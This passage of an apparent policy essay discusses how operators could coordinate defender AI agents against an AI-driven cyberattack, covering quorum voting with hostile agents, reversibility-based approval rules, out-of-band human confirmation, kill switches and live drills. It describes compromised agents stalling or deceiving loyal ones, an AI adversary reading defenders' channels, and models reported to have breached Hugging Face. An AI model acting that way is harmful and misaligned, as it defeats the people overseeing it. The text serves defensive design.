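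When researchers added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight loyal ones, the group usually ran out of time before reaching agreement. It rarely settled on a bad number, but stalling a defence is still useful to an attacker. The hostile agents could not impersonate others or tell different agents different things, so a real adversary would have more options. Both models tested were small and came from one family, so newer ones would probably do better.

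As with the handshake, ordinary code should run the procedure. The model decides how to vote, and the code sends, counts and checks the votes.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents, because their outputs vary and the number of hostile agents can grow as an infection spreads. Varying outputs matter less when code runs the procedure, since the proofs allow loyal agents to start with different opinions. Growth in the number of hostile agents is more serious, because a group of ten that is safe with two hostile members would exceed the limit if two more were infected during the vote. Short votes and fresh sessions for each vote would reduce this risk.

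Another approach is to let agents learn which neighbours to trust. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) reports that its method preserved the honest agents' performance where earlier methods collapsed. The tests used tasks whose answers anyone can verify, but defenders often can't verify in time whether a server is infected.

Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues note that their method only ensures that everyone uses the same input, and that a faulty source can give everyone the same meaningless value. If the adversary alters a log that ten loyal agents rely on, they can all agree to cut off a healthy hospital server.

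### How much to stake on an order

Some hostile agents will pass every check, so operators should limit what anyone can do with a single accepted order. The limit should depend mainly on how hard the action would be to undo.

Let *p* be the probability that B's warning about server 12 is true. Acting on a false warning costs *W*, and ignoring a true one costs *D*. Acting is better on average if:

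*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose ignoring a true warning does 5 units of harm and a mistaken one-hour block does 1. A's agent should then block the server when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. If the order is to erase the server, and a mistaken erasure does 100 units of harm, *p* has to be above 100/105, or about 95%. An authenticated warning from one ally might justify the block, but never the erasure. These harm figures are invented, and operators would have to estimate their own in advance.

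A group of ten that can tolerate three hostile members might use rules like these:

| Action | Example | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Warn that server 12 may be infected | One authenticated agent |
| Easy to undo | Block server 12 for up to an hour | One authorised agent, and no contradiction from A's own logs |
| Hard to undo | Disconnect a data centre for a day | Seven votes from agents on at least three base models, and a person at the data centre's operator |
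| Impossible to undo | Erase machines or destroy keys | Nine votes, and people at two operators |

With a quorum of seven and three hostile agents, the adversary has to deceive four loyal agents to get a false order approved. With a quorum of nine, it has to deceive six, but any two hostile or disconnected agents can then block the decision. The higher quorum is reasonable for erasing machines, because the group can usually disconnect them first and erase them later.

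Short blocks can add up to serious damage. A compromised agent could renew a one-hour block every hour, or block fifty servers at once. The receiving software should enforce its own daily cap on blocks and refuse to renew a block without new evidence. Some servers, such as those that control medical equipment, may be too important to block for even an hour on one agent's word.

An agent's authority can also grow unnoticed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that has permission to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. It recommends new approval whenever an agent gets another tool. For defender agents, that approval should come from every operator whose systems the new tool could affect.

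Several reports should count for more than one only if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose the odds that server 12 is infected start at 1 to 9, and each report is five times as likely if the server is infected as if it isn't. Three independent reports raise the odds to 125 to 9, a probability of about 93%. If all three agents read the same log, the odds rise only to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Each report should therefore name the source of its evidence, such as the server's own log, the provider's traffic records or a scan of the disk, so that A's software can count sources instead of agents.

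### When the usual channels are suspect

An attacker inside a company's network can often read its email and chat, including messages about the attack. Microsoft reported in March 2022 that members of the hacking group Lapsus$ had joined victims' crisis calls and read their internal chat to learn how the victims were responding. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises ransomware victims to coordinate out-of-band, by telephone or another channel that doesn't run over the affected systems. An AI adversary could simultaneously read every channel it had access to.

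Defenders need a fallback channel with its own devices, accounts and network connection. A second chat program is little help if staff log in to it with the same company account. A telephone call may also run over equipment the adversary controls, so operators should have more than one fallback.

A fallback channel can be slow and still be useful, because operators that exchanged root keys before the crisis only have to confirm what has changed since then. Two people can read out and check the hash of a revocation list in a minute or two, however long the list is. They can confirm a replacement key in the same way, for instance after B's staff use the offline root key to certify a new issuing service.

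The person on the telephone also needs authenticating, because a familiar face or voice doesn't prove identity. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. An adversary with recordings of B's security chief could probably imitate the chief's face and voice too.

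Calling back on a number stored beforehand stops a caller who merely claims to be B, but not an adversary that can redirect calls. Operators can also exchange printed cards of one-time codes in person. A's staff read out a line number, and B's staff answer with the six-digit code on that line and then cross it out. Someone who imitates the voice perfectly but has no card has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. The adversary could still relay the challenge to B's real staff, so both sides should also confirm the order itself, each using a separate code. Nobody should photograph the cards or store them on a computer.

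### Waiting for people

The attack continues while agents wait for human confirmation. If the number of infected machines doubled every ten minutes (an invented rate), it would grow by a factor of eight during a half-hour wait and about 4,000 during a two-hour wait.

There may also be too few people to check every order. Suppose a thousand agents each give one order every ten minutes, and checking an order takes two minutes. That makes 6,000 orders an hour, and checking them all would take 200 people working without a break. If only 1% of the orders are hard to undo, two people can check those. Otsuka and colleagues similarly say that a standard that sends each approval request to a person's phone can't keep up with autonomous agents. People who have to approve hundreds of requests would also probably stop reading them.

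Operators therefore have to decide what happens if nobody answers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags dangerous activity by the company's own agents, responders have to pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face.

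Pausing by default is sensible for a company's own agents, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm. Between operators, the same rule would let an adversary shut down an ally by raising an alarm and preventing the ally's staff from answering the phone for half an hour. A better rule is to carry out easily reversed actions at once, let them lapse unless a person confirms them, and never treat a lack of response as approval for an irreversible action. Some attacks will get further under this rule, but an adversary can't trigger an irreversible action just by keeping staff from responding.

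### What operators would have to agree and rehearse

Nobody could negotiate all of this during an attack. The operators would need a written agreement on at least the following:

- which operators belong to the group, which root keys they use, and who can admit a new member
- how often revocation lists appear, and what an agent may still accept when one is late
- who can suspend an agent, and how its operator gets it back
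- which actions agents may request from one another, with a quorum and a time limit for each
- how to count agents that share a model, a cloud provider or a software library
- which people can confirm an order, by which channels, and what happens if they don't answer
- who pays if a member blocks a healthy server in good faith

Whether the other items work may depend on the last one, because a company liable for every mistaken block will probably set its agents to ignore warnings.

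No group of operators appears to have published an agreement of this kind or rehearsed one with its agents. The nearest examples cover only parts of it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule and Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch each apply inside one company. Axios reports that the kill switch can stop a single agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials it needs. CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025, but the playbook covers how people share information and doesn't address agents that authenticate one another. According to Smith and colleagues, players in RAND's exercise thought a response plan was essential and believed the United States had neither worked one out nor built the means to carry it out.

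Most of these arrangements would need live drills, because a tabletop discussion wouldn't test them. The operators could switch off the issuer for six hours and count the agents that lose contact. They could revoke a loyal agent without warning its owner and time how long the agent takes to return. Testers could take over one operator's agents, or all those built on one base model, and try to get a harmless decoy server erased. They could also phone staff, imitating a colleague's voice, and ask for a one-time code. The group would have to repeat the tests regularly, some of them unannounced, because software and staff change.
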